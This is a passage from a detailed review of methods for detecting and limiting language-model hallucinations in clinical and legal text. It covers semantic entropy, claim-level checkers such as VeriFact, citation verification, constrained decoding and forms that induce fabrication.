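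These were small models, two or three generations old, and the result concerns detectors meant to catch every kind of hallucination. Dubanowska and colleagues suggest building narrower detectors, such as a probe that tests whether the model knows a given entity. The finding is still a serious concern for hospitals, because a vendor could train a probe on discharge summaries, report a good score on other discharge summaries, and sell it for visit notes, where it might do no better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues' probe also did worse on unfamiliar questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no labelled training examples.

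### Uncertainty on clinical questions

Semantic entropy carries over, at least in part, to short medical questions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) finds it the strongest overall of the uncertainty measures compared on clinical questions, even for a model with only 3 billion weights. Models adapted to medicine did not have consistently better uncertainty estimates than general ones. *Calibrated?* (2026) also calls semantic entropy the most consistently calibrated method for clinical questions, but reports that mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion distort models' accuracy and confidence.

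The most practical test is in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) put 706 questions about medical scans to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 15 times each, and discarded every question whose answers had entropy above a threshold. They used base-10 logarithms, so their stricter threshold of 0.3 is about 0.69 nats, which would have rejected the birthday example.

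| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 706 questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions kept | 334 | 499 |
| Accuracy on the questions kept | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers removed | 77% | 50% |
| Right answers removed | 30% | 12% |

(The paper gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1's accuracy after filtering, but its results for the two sets of images, and its stated gain of 13.5 points, imply 68.3%. The last two rows follow from the other figures.)

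Much of the gain came from dropping hard questions rather than from spotting errors among similar ones. In the larger image set, GPT-4o named the type of scan correctly 82% of the time before filtering and 84% after. Its accuracy on the 125 questions about abnormalities was 14%, and the filter discarded 114 of them. Declining to answer these was sensible, but radiologists want help with abnormalities more than with identifying the type of scan.

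The filter can let through errors that a model makes consistently. GPT-4.1's answers were consistent enough to pass on 31 of the 125 abnormality questions, but 28 of those 31 answers were wrong. Its accuracy on these abnormality questions was lower after filtering than before. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o's wrong answer about an MRI scan had an entropy of zero.

Models are similarly overconfident on harder clinical reasoning problems. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measures confidence by agreement between repeated answers, and finds that even o1 and DeepSeek-R1 gave consistent answers far more often than their low accuracy justified. This would be expected if a common association led a model to the same wrong answer on each run, such as blaming a cough on a drug the patient had not yet taken.

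### Uncertainty about a note

A model can also be completely certain of a statement that its source does not support. In an example from Huang, a passage names the previous holder of an office, and a model asked who holds it today gives the current holder's name. The model may show no uncertainty about that name, although the passage doesn't contain it.

Stock phrases in clinical notes carry the same risk. If a scribe adds an invented "lungs clear" to all ten drafts of a note, the entropy of that statement will be zero. Accurate drafts can also raise a false alarm if they leave out different details. To avoid such false alarms in longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and measure the entropy of the model's new answers. This method still only measures whether the model repeats its answers, so it can't confirm that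 anyone made a given statement during a visit.

Token uncertainty is somewhat informative for grounded answers. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) reports a normalised entropy of 0.36 for wrong answers and 0.29 for correct ones, but the two groups overlap so much that many correct answers look as uncertain as wrong ones. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) first checks whether a claim is faithful to the retrieved text, then uses the result to choose an uncertainty measure that helps estimate whether the claim is true. Semantic entropy worked best for faithful claims, and a different measure of disagreement worked best for unfaithful ones.

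*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) tested uncertainty signals on 100 discharge summaries by doctors and 100 by language models, in which medical experts had marked every passage that the hospital record did not support. In one summary, a doctor told the patient to continue metoprolol and simvastatin at the home dose, which the record didn't mention. The advice may well have been right, so a model with good medical knowledge would probably show little uncertainty about it.

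Eight existing methods, adapted to score individual tokens, mostly did poorly. In the main comparison, which used two medical models, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.64. This was not quite a fair test, because the summaries already existed and could not be sampled again, so the researchers instead had a model explain each sentence ten times and measured how much the explanations varied.

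Their own method runs the finished summary through a model twice, once with the hospital record and once without it, and compares the probability of every token. If the record raises the probability of "metoprolol" from 1% to 60%, the log probability rises by ln 60 ≈ 4.1, which suggests that the record supports the word. If the probability is 40% both times, the difference is zero, and the word probably came from patterns learned in training or from the surrounding sentence. A classifier combines these differences with hundreds of other features, including signals from inside the model. The most consistently useful feature was a related measure of how removing the record changes the model's raw scores.

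The researchers judged the methods mainly by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random flagging would score about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the models'. With Mistral 7B, a small general model, the new method scored 0.60 on the doctors' summaries, against 0.09 for the best older method. Its lead was smaller on the models' summaries, which are closer to what a hospital's software would produce, at 0.31 against 0.21. With Llama 3.1 70B, it was barely ahead, at 0.19 against 0.18.

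The method is also a trained classifier, so Dubanowska and colleagues' warning applies to it. All 200 summaries draw on records from one medical centre, and Xiao and colleagues did not test the method on radiology reports, progress notes or scribes' drafts. Standard phrases could also look unsupported when they are true. If "lungs clear" is already 90% likely without a transcript, a transcript of a real examination can hardly make it more likely. Conversely, the comparison would rate a false penicillin allergy copied from the chart as well supported, because the record makes the word far more likely.

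## Does checking each claim against a source work?

Claim-level verification checks every statement in a text against a source, as a doctor who suspects that a draft contains an invented drug can look for it in the chart. It doesn't depend on the model being uncertain, so it could catch an invented "lungs clear" that the model would repeat in all ten drafts. To do so in practice, it must find the right evidence and judge it correctly.

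### From a draft to a list of verdicts

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system that checks hospital summaries against patients' records. Most claim checkers follow much the same steps. In the paper's example, a language model has summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection.

1. A language model splits the summary into short claims that are each either true or false. One was "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."
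2. Software splits the patient's notes in the same way and retrieves the facts closest to each claim. Here it found nursing notes recording that staff had intubated the man for a procedure.
3. A language model judges whether the facts support the claim. VeriFact has three verdicts: supported, not supported (contradicted or only partly backed up) and not addressed (absent from the notes). The intubation claim was not supported.
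4. Software or a person deletes the claim, corrects it or flags it for review. VeriFact only flags. It labelled 27 of this summary's 30 claims supported, two not supported and one not addressed.

Errors can begin when a model splits a text into claims. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot show. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) also cites work in which some models produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others, so an error rate per fact depends partly on which model did the splitting.

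### Re-reading an answer or looking it up

A model can also check its own answer without outside evidence. In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in the draft, answers each question separately from memory, and revises the draft. This could correct an error when the model has the right fact but didn't produce it in response to the original question. If the model lacks the fact, it may confirm its mistake.

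*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) compared three methods on engineering questions, using a score for factual consistency. Self-checking scored 55.9, retrieval without checking 60.8, and checking against retrieved documents 71.4. Joseph reports a 28% improvement over both simpler methods, but the improvement over retrieval was only 17%. The results don't include the models' scores with neither retrieval nor checking, so they can't show whether self-checking helped.

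The evidence that outside sources help is better in law. Liu and colleagues had five models look for false citations in the same excerpts, once from memory and once with access to a case-law database and web search. All five found more of the errors with access to these sources, and GPT-5's share rose from 58.2% to 84.4%. Some of that gain may come from working in many steps instead of one. But with lookups, Gemini 2.5 Flash also raised so many more false alarms that only 17% of its flags were right, down from 25%.

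This fits Kim and colleagues' re-test, in which methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected more persistent errors than methods based on the model's own uncertainty. A chat assistant has no chart or transcript to check against, so it must first search for evidence, as Haque and colleagues' tiered search system does.

### Hospital summaries against the record

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. Each patient had two summaries, the doctor's original and one by Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open model. The summaries yielded 13,290 statements, some short claims and some whole sentences. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. The majority vote set the reference answer, and other doctors settled disputed cases.

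| Model-written summaries | Clinicians' agreement with each other | VeriFact's agreement with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The abstract's figures are weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. VeriFact's 92.7% is for sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5% is for short claims, on which VeriFact had no real advantage. The comparison also favours VeriFact because it was measured against the clinicians' majority vote, while clinicians were measured against each other. A majority vote removes some individual slips, so it is easier to agree with the vote than with another clinician. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives slightly different figures, 93.2% agreement on a dataset of 13,070 statements,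 but makes the same comparison with 88.5%.

High agreement comes mostly from the many statements that are plainly right. When at least one of the three clinicians marked a short claim in a model-written summary as not supported, agreement fell to 34%. That is about the rate expected if just one clinician disagreed each time, because only one of the three pairs would agree. The clinicians evidently rarely all agreed that a claim was an error, so it is hard to measure how reliably any software finds errors.

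VeriFact did worse on the doctors' own summaries, matching the reference answer for about 79% of statements even when the researchers merged the two negative verdicts into one. The doctors had talked to their patients and read notes that are missing from MIMIC-III, so they included true statements for which VeriFact could find no evidence. VeriFact would probably also wrongly flag details that a doctor learned at the bedside and added to a model's draft.

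Merging the two negative verdicts helped because VeriFact often confuses them. In the bile-duct case, it marked a history of cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) as not supported. Its stated reason was that the retrieved facts didn't mention the condition, which by the paper's definition makes the claim not addressed. The distinction matters to a doctor because a contradiction needs correcting, but an unaddressed claim may be new information.

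### Most of Duke's flags were false alarms

Researchers at Duke University adapted VeriFact to monitor Scout, a tool clinicians use to search and summarise charts. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues report that the automated judge, GPT-4.1, found 51 errors in 70 outputs. They then checked by hand every claim in the outputs for five patients.

The judge had passed 170 of those 187 claims and flagged 17. All 170 were correct, but so were 11 of the flagged claims, which the chart did support. In several cases the judge missed evidence that Scout had cited, and in others it treated a fair paraphrase as inaccurate. The other six flagged claims were unsupported, though two of them were true and only lacked the right citation.

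The judge agreed with the human reviewers on 94% of claims, which appears as good as VeriFact's result, but about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Agreement was still high because errors were rare. A hospital that used the share of claims flagged as Scout's error rate would have reported 9.1%, when the reviewers found 3.2%. The rate that Bodanki and colleagues measured for Epic's summaries with their detector could have the same problem.

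The result is more encouraging for screening. A reviewer who read only the 17 flagged claims would have found all six unsupported ones and skipped the other 170, or 91% of the total. But five outputs are a small sample. Even if the claims were independent, finding no errors among the 170 unflagged claims would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2%.

### Checks built into the drafting

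Some systems check the draft before anyone sees it. MedAgentBrief, which Grolleau and colleagues designed for discharge summaries, first writes a draft from the admission note and the final progress note. It then goes through the other progress notes in date order, adds important information from each, and tags every addition with its source note. A last pass removes or softens any unsupported claims it finds, and the tags become citations that a doctor can follow.

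With GPT-4o, this raised the share of clinically vital facts in the summary from 48% to 65%, compared with a single prompt containing all the notes. Every other model tested also improved. The score measures what the summary includes, so the gain probably comes mostly from reading the notes one at a time. Grolleau and colleagues didn't test the last pass separately, and the score doesn't measure how many hallucinations that pass removed.

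Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, targeted hallucinations more directly. Their system first keeps only the sentences that seem most important, then drafts a summary and tests each sentence in two ways. The first test uses attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. The system measures the share of that weight on the patient's record rather than on the summary so far, and flags sentences with a low share. In the second test, a language model judges whether the record explicitly states what the sentence claims. The system rewrites the flagged sentences and tests again until the scores settle or it reaches a limit.

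In one case the record described a patient who had been well until 10 days earlier, and the summary misstated this as a "10-year-old male". The detector flagged that error, along with a claim that a tumour was benign when the laboratory result was still pending. It also flagged the patient's sex as missing from the record, although the record uses the word "he".

Human raters saw a large improvement. On a scale from 1 (no hallucination) to 5 (severe), their average rating fell from 3.74 to 1.91 for a psychiatric note, from 3.91 to 2.09 for a heart and lung note and from 4.13 to 1.96 for a cancer note. But they rated summaries of only these three notes, and the ordinary model's summary of each one contained hallucinations. At most eight of the 23 raters had a medical degree. When a language model scored summaries from the full datasets on a similar scale, the gains over the same base model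 were much smaller, from 2.11 to 1.88 on hospital notes and from 2.20 to 2.08 on visit summaries. The effect on an ordinary note is therefore probably much smaller than in the human ratings.

### What a reviewer gets from a citation checker

The clearest test is in law, because researchers can plant errors and know where they are. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, which chatbots were unlikely to have helped write, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case decided, most of which were wrong. GPT-5 worked as an agent, choosing which citations to look up and which opinions to read.

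It found 84.4% of the errors, a figure known as recall. A reviewer also needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that point to a real error. The paper's abstract leaves this out but gives an F1 score of 55.0%, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for P gives

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.408

The paper's full results confirm this, with a precision of 40.8%, meaning that about six in ten flags were false alarms. The last two rows of the table show what a reviewer would face in a set of documents with 100 errors.

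| | GPT-5, from memory | GPT-5, with lookups | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 58.2% | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 36.9% | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 45.2% | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Errors found, of 100 | 58 | 84 | 63 |
| False alarms | 100 | 122 | 20 |

Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, has the best F1 but misses more than a third of the errors. A law clerk screening hundreds of filings might prefer it, but a lawyer about to sign a brief should prefer GPT-5, since rereading 122 sound citations is better than submitting a false one.

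Precision would be lower on most real documents because errors are rarer in them than in the test, where about a quarter of the citations contained one. In a set of briefs with a quarter as many errors and the same number of false alarms, only about one flag in seven would mark a real error. However, a few of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were human typos in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and the researchers corrected the answer key.

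### Existence is a lookup and support is a judgement

GPT-5's recall varied with the kind of error. It found every invented case and every mismatched case name, 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated holdings, but only 53% of wrong page references. The perfect score for invented cases may overstate its ability, because the researchers made them up using law-report series that don't exist. The cases chatbots invent tend to cite real series, so they look less suspicious.

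Even a lookup is reliable only if the database is complete. The test contained 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, the free database the agents used. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%, after looking for other evidence. Many page references were also impossible to check, because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. In Canada, where one free database covers all courts, a tribunal has described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search".

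Checking whether a real case supports a statement is harder, even with the text at hand. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations passages of legal writing, each with the page it cited or a wrong page substituted for it. The models detected 93–100% of the substitutions when the page came from an unrelated case. When it was a different page from the right case, they detected only 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Reviewers agreed with Verma's labels for 84–88% of a small sample, so a few of the "wrong" pages may have been acceptable, but not enough to explain the gap.

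In one example, a brief quoted a court on why judges must read statements in context, but the page supplied as the source was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something that was not there. When GPT-5 failed to flag a wrong page, it invented a justification like this about two-thirds of the time. A model used as a checker can therefore hallucinate too, and its explanation may reassure a lawyer who would otherwise have read the page.

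A stricter prompt told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the same topic. This raised GPT-5's detection of wrong pages in court opinions from 56% to 69%, but it also raised false alarms on valid citations from 12% to 17%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, false alarms rose from 12% to 36%. When GPT-5 failed to flag a wrong page for a passage with a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, which an ordinary text search would have revealed without a language model.

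*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests models on 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. The models see the whole court opinion, which may support the claim, contradict it or not address it. Seven models were right 81–97% of the time. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims the opinion didn't address. Llama 3.3 70B accepted almost half of the latter and Gemini 3 Flash under 4%, though the researchers had also used Gemini 3 Flash to build the test.

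Some claims that are absent from the source are still true. One claim described an appeal as involving a driver who left the scene of an accident that injured someone. The opinion cited only the section of the traffic law that covers this offence. Most models labelled the claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz count that label as an error because the words aren't in the opinion, but many lawyers would accept the claim.

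Designers of clinical checkers face the same choice. If a chart lists metformin and high blood sugar but never names diabetes, a doctor may reasonably infer the diagnosis. AgenticSum's instructions forbid any inference from medical knowledge, so it would flag "history of diabetes". VeriFact allows some clinical interpretation and might pass it. Loosening the rule reduces false alarms but lets through more plausible inventions. Neither domain has a lookup, like the one for case law, that can settle whether an inference is justified. A hospital can look up whether a drug is on the medication list, but not whether the notes as a whole justify a diagnosis.

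### Cost, delay and shared errors

GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Half of the excerpts had no more than two citations, but the average was about 3.5, so it took roughly 4.4 steps per citation. At that rate, the longest brief the researchers collected, which had over 1,000 citations, would take more than 4,000 steps. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit in 29.5% of runs, and those runs accounted for more than a third of its misses. It also repeated the same citation lookup in about 40% of runs.

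A chart summary can be expensive to check as well. Epic's summaries averaged 60 facts, so a system like VeriFact would need about 60 searches and 60 verdicts per summary. MedAgentBrief cost more and took longer than a single prompt with every model tested. A delay that is acceptable for a discharge summary would annoy someone waiting for a chatbot's reply.

The checker may also make the same mistakes as the writer. In VeriFact's tests, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them. A model that misreads an abbreviation when writing a summary could misread it again when checking the claims. Chung and colleagues didn't repeat the test with a different judge, so the size of this problem is unknown.

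Using several models as judges should help when their errors differ. In Demir and Canbaz's benchmark they mostly did, and there were only eight claims that all seven models got wrong. Demir and Canbaz suggest a majority vote, which would be wrong on at most 4.65% of the claims, the share that at least four models got wrong. That is lower than the average model's error rate of about 9%, but higher than Gemini 3 Flash's rate of about 3%. Adding weaker judges to a strong one can make the result worse.

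A panel of judges cannot correct an error in the source. VeriFact treats the chart as the truth, so it would pass a claim that a patient is allergic to penicillin if someone recorded that allergy by mistake years earlier. It could also reject a correct new statement because an outdated note contradicts it.

### Facts that are missing

A claim checker examines only what the text contains. An empty summary has no unsupported claims, and deleting every doubtful line improves the score even if some of those lines were true and important. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact does not detect omissions. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge a similar limitation with subtle omissions in AgenticSum, whose first step may discard a sentence that the summary needs.

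MedFactEval, an evaluation method from Grolleau and colleagues, checks whether a summary includes the most important facts, rather than whether each of its claims is supported by a source. For each of 30 patients, senior doctors chose three facts that a good discharge summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Ten language models then voted on whether each fact appeared in the summary. For summaries that MedAgentBrief wrote with GPT-4o, the result of the vote agreed with the majority of seven physicians with a kappa of 81%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement. A single physician compared with the other six averaged 67%. For DeepSeek-R1's summaries, the models scored only two points higher than a single physician.

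These figures are more reassuring than VeriFact's, partly because the question is easier. Checking whether a summary mentions a planned operation is close to a lookup, while deciding whether a long chart supports a claim requires searching the chart and interpreting it.

Omissions were the most common failure in every system tested. The summaries contradicted 10–25% of the key facts, for example by describing a switch between two blood thinners as the start of a new treatment. With a score of 65%, MedAgentBrief with GPT-4o left out about one vital fact per patient. The doctors picked the facts from the original discharge summaries, so a few may not have been in the notes the model received, but probably not a third of them.

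MedFactEval needs a doctor to choose the facts for each patient. A hospital can use it to compare systems or test an update on a fixed set of cases, but a new patient's summary can't be checked this way until a doctor has listed the facts for that patient.

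## What can constrained generation prevent?

Constrained generation limits what a model can write, for example to the fields of a form, a list of diagnosis codes or the words of a source. It can make an invented drug name impossible, but the model may still pick the wrong drug from the real ones. A claim checker, which looks for errors after the model has written them, can't guarantee that no invented name gets through.

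### From a list to the next token

The usual method is constrained decoding, in which software intervenes each time the model is about to add a token. For example, it could restrict the drug field on a form to names on the hospital's list.

1. The model gives every token a probability, as usual.
2. Software works out which tokens could come next in a name on the list. It often stores the names as a trie, a tree in which names with the same beginning share a branch.
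3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides each remaining probability by their total, Z, so that they sum to one again, and then picks a token.
5. It repeats these steps until the name is complete.

In a constructed example, a patient takes bisoprolol, a beta blocker, and the hospital's list includes bisoprolol and metolazone, a diuretic. Without the list, the model would write "metoravil", which does not exist, 60% of the time, bisoprolol 25% and metolazone 5%. The other 10% of the time, it would write unlisted names with different beginnings.

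For the first token, the model gives "meto" a probability of 65% and "biso" 25%. Both can begin a listed name, so the software removes only the other 10%, which raises "meto" to 72%. After "meto", the model gives "ravil" a probability of 92%, but "metoravil" isn't on the list, so the software removes "ravil" and leaves only "lazone".

| | No constraint | Unlisted tokens removed step by step | Unlisted names removed whole |
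|---|---|---|---|
| Metoravil (invented) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Metolazone (real but wrong) | 5% | 72% | 17% |
| Bisoprolol (right) | 25% | 28% | 83% |
| Other unlisted names | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the results most people would expect from a list. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the two procedures can give different results, because step-by-step removal doesn't account for how likely each beginning is to lead to a permitted ending.

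Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the constraint never lowers the chance of the right answer, as long as the list contains that answer and the prompt and prior reasoning stay the same. In the example, the chance of bisoprolol rises from 25% to 28%. However, the constraint also turns an obvious error into a plausible one, because a pharmacist would query "metoravil" but might well dispense metolazone. If the list lacked bisoprolol, the model could not write the right answer.

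The same thing happens in real software. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model completing code that calculates the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice was `matrix_rank`, which the installed version no longer offered, and its second was the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. Constrained decoding instead favoured `matrix_power`, a real function that does something else. The probability of `matrix_power` rose from 0.20% to 57.70% because it shares a beginning with the forbidden name. The paper's remedy is to go back and change an earlier token when the constraint blocks most of what the model would have written next. On real code from GitHub, this improved results by up to 39% over ordinary constrained decoding.

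*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls Z the feasible mass and shows that the constraint distorts the output more when Z is low. In the drug example, Z is 90% at the first token but only 8% at the second. Software could treat a value that low as a warning and leave the field for a person to fill in.

### Forms, codes and citations

The loosest constraint fixes only the layout. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* describes letters that explain a cancer panel's recommendations to patients. When the researchers relied on a template in the prompt, the model altered headings and left out required fields. Constrained decoding guarantees the fixed parts but not the content of the sections that vary, so clinicians need to review only those sections.

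Limiting a model to a closed vocabulary also restricts the content of its output. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026), which applies this method to customs codes, describes an earlier study of death certificates. Researchers trained a small LLaMA model on the certificates and let it write only valid codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. The model was about as accurate as a conventional classifier, which can only choose from a fixed set of labels.

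Capable models may not need enforcement. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) tested 33 models on choosing primary-care codes from a search engine's results. Most models invented almost no codes when given these results. Choosing the right code was harder, and only 10 of the 33 had an F1 score above 0.85. A billing system will accept a valid code even if it is for the wrong condition.

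Software can build a new list of permitted citations for each answer. Google's research system AMIE retrieves clinical guidelines, then generates decoding constraints from them. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE on 100 simulated patients in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. Specialists judged that AMIE supported its treatments with explicit guideline references in 100% of cases at each of three visits, compared with 86–92% for primary-care physicians. The study compared a whole system with people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. A permitted reference can also be the wrong one for the sentence it follows.

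The strictest form of constrained generation allows only words from the source. Schmidt and Cimiano (2025), in *Grammar-constrained decoding for structured information extraction with fine-tuned generative models*, study a related design for clinical-trial abstracts that combines a grammar with a pointer generator, which can copy words from the input. A milder version lets the model fill in a value but requires an exact quotation beside it. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a protocol for a prostate-cancer study, requires this for every field extracted from free text. A text search can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, but an exact quotation can still mislead. For example, "history of diabetes" can be quoted exactly from a record that says "no history of diabetes".

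### A filter for numbers

Software can apply the same idea to a finished text by rejecting any number that is missing from the input. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes such a filter in MedROAD V3, a system that estimates every five minutes a cardiac intensive-care patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours. When the risk crosses a threshold, a Claude model writes a three-sentence alert from the risk score and the five factors that influenced it most. The filter extracts the numbers in the alert and looks for each one in the prompt, allowing for rounding. If fewer than 90% match, the system discards the alert and fills in a fixed template.

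Boulanger tested the filter, along with a second check of the alert's form, on 180 alerts based on past patients' records. The two checks rejected seven alerts, all wrongly, so the test did not show the filter catching a fabrication. The filter rejected three alerts that correctly said "within the next 12 h" because 12 was not among the permitted numbers. The form check rejected the other four because it treated "white" in "white blood cell count" as a description of the patient.

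In Boulanger's words, the filter "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation". An alert that recommends the wrong treatment still passes if it quotes every number correctly, and so does one that names a drug without a dose. Because of a bug, the software described any change in troponin, a marker of heart damage, as "rising", even when the level was falling. The filter could not detect this because it compares only numbers. The fixed template made a similar error in one example, where it named a factor that lowered the risk as a main reason for the high score, although all its numbers matched.

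The filter suits a short alert with a few permitted numbers. It would be much weaker for a chart summary, because a long chart contains so many numbers that an invented dose of 20 mg would probably match a 20 somewhere. To catch the error, the software would have to check that the 20 belonged to the same drug, which is closer to verifying a claim than to looking up a number.

### Forms with no box for "not stated"

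A constraint can also cause a fabrication. Suppose an allergy field offers only "penicillin", "latex", "other" and "none", and nobody mentioned allergies during the visit. Every permitted answer is then unsupported. "None" may be the most dangerous, because a doctor could rely on it when prescribing.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on social-media posts that showed the number of replies but not their text, so any definite description of the public reaction was a fabrication. The models had to describe that reaction first in prose, then in a form with an "insufficient evidence" option, and finally in a form whose required fields had no such option.

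| Model | Fabricated in prose | In a form with the option | In a form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly, since its fabrication rate rose from 2% to 100% when only the format changed. The other results give less support to Usman's general claim that the form itself causes hallucination. Most of the open models already fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the form could add little. Haiku scored 0% because it refused to fill in the form and wrote prose instead, which a hospital's software would probably register as a crash.

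A second test used support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a list, and it invented one in all 20 trials. In the free-text field for a customer quotation, it wrote that none was available. A closed list allows such a disclaimer only if its designer included one as an option. The Claude models fabricated nothing in this test, so a model's behaviour with one form does not reliably predict its behaviour with another.

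Adding an option to abstain isn't always enough. Usman repeated the social-media test with constrained decoding on five open models, allowing them to answer "insufficient evidence" or leave a value empty. In 200 trials, the models never did either in the three fields that described the reaction. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found a milder version of the problem in small Qwen3 models that had to pick one of ten software tools or answer "None". Restricting them to those eleven answers made them better at choosing a tool when one was suitable. When no tool was suitable, the restriction made them correctly answer "None" less often in four of six model-language combinations, by up to 29.5 percentage points. The probability removed by the constraint predicted the loss on individual questions only when it exceeded about half, which supports treating a low Z as a warning.

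Models also apply a "not documented" option inconsistently. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had two GPT-5.4 models fill in 17 fields from hospital discharge summaries with "yes", "no" or "not documented", using three differently worded prompts. Agreement between prompts was moderate, with a median kappa of about 0.7 for both models. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented", so the wording mainly affected whether the models treated a finding as denied or not mentioned, rather than whether they treated it as present. The study had no reference answers, so it can't show which prompt produced more accurate answers.

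A system at University Medicine Essen in Germany produced better results. In *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG*, Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues (2026) used it to fill in 74 fields for each of 99 lymphoma patients. The system could leave any field empty, and it had to cite source passages for every value. Physicians checked all 7,326 answers and accepted 96.5%. Of the 2,886 fields the system left empty, 96.8% were correctly empty. It filled in only one field that should have been empty.

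The physicians recorded no hallucinations, but Çinar-Koraş and colleagues count a value as a hallucination only if no cited passage supports it. They list 228 wrong values separately, and some of these, such as the date of one event entered for another, would count as hallucinations under a broader definition. Physicians accepted only 84.3% of the answers in date fields, and when the system left a date empty, it was right only 69.8% of the time. The study also has no comparison with a form that required every field, so we can't attribute the low number of invented values solely to the option to leave fields empty.

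### Invented software packages

Programming offers an unusually clear test of closed lists. Programmers install ready-made code, called packages, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and anyone can check whether a package is in the registry. Invented names are a security risk because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and fill the package with malware.

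*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) covers 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names in the answers did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, so asking a second model would not have exposed them.

Earlier versions of the study used package lists from 2025. Churilov later checked the live registries and found that 161 supposedly invented names belonged to packages that had existed before the models mentioned them. A filter based on the old lists would have blocked all 161. Other apparent inventions were correct code, because programs can import a package under a different name. For example, code that imports `cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`.

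A filter that checks only whether a name is on a current list would approve an invented name once it was registered. Within about six months, someone had registered roughly 1% of the invented names, at least one of them with malware. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) therefore follows the registry check with a classifier that estimates risk from ten features of the name and its registry entry.

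Enforcing valid names during generation has produced mixed results. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026, *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*) built grammars from the documentation of code libraries so that a model could use only documented functions and settings. They tested the grammars with three small open models on three benchmarks. The share of answers with invented features fell in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and rose in the other three. The share of correct answers fell in six of the nine.

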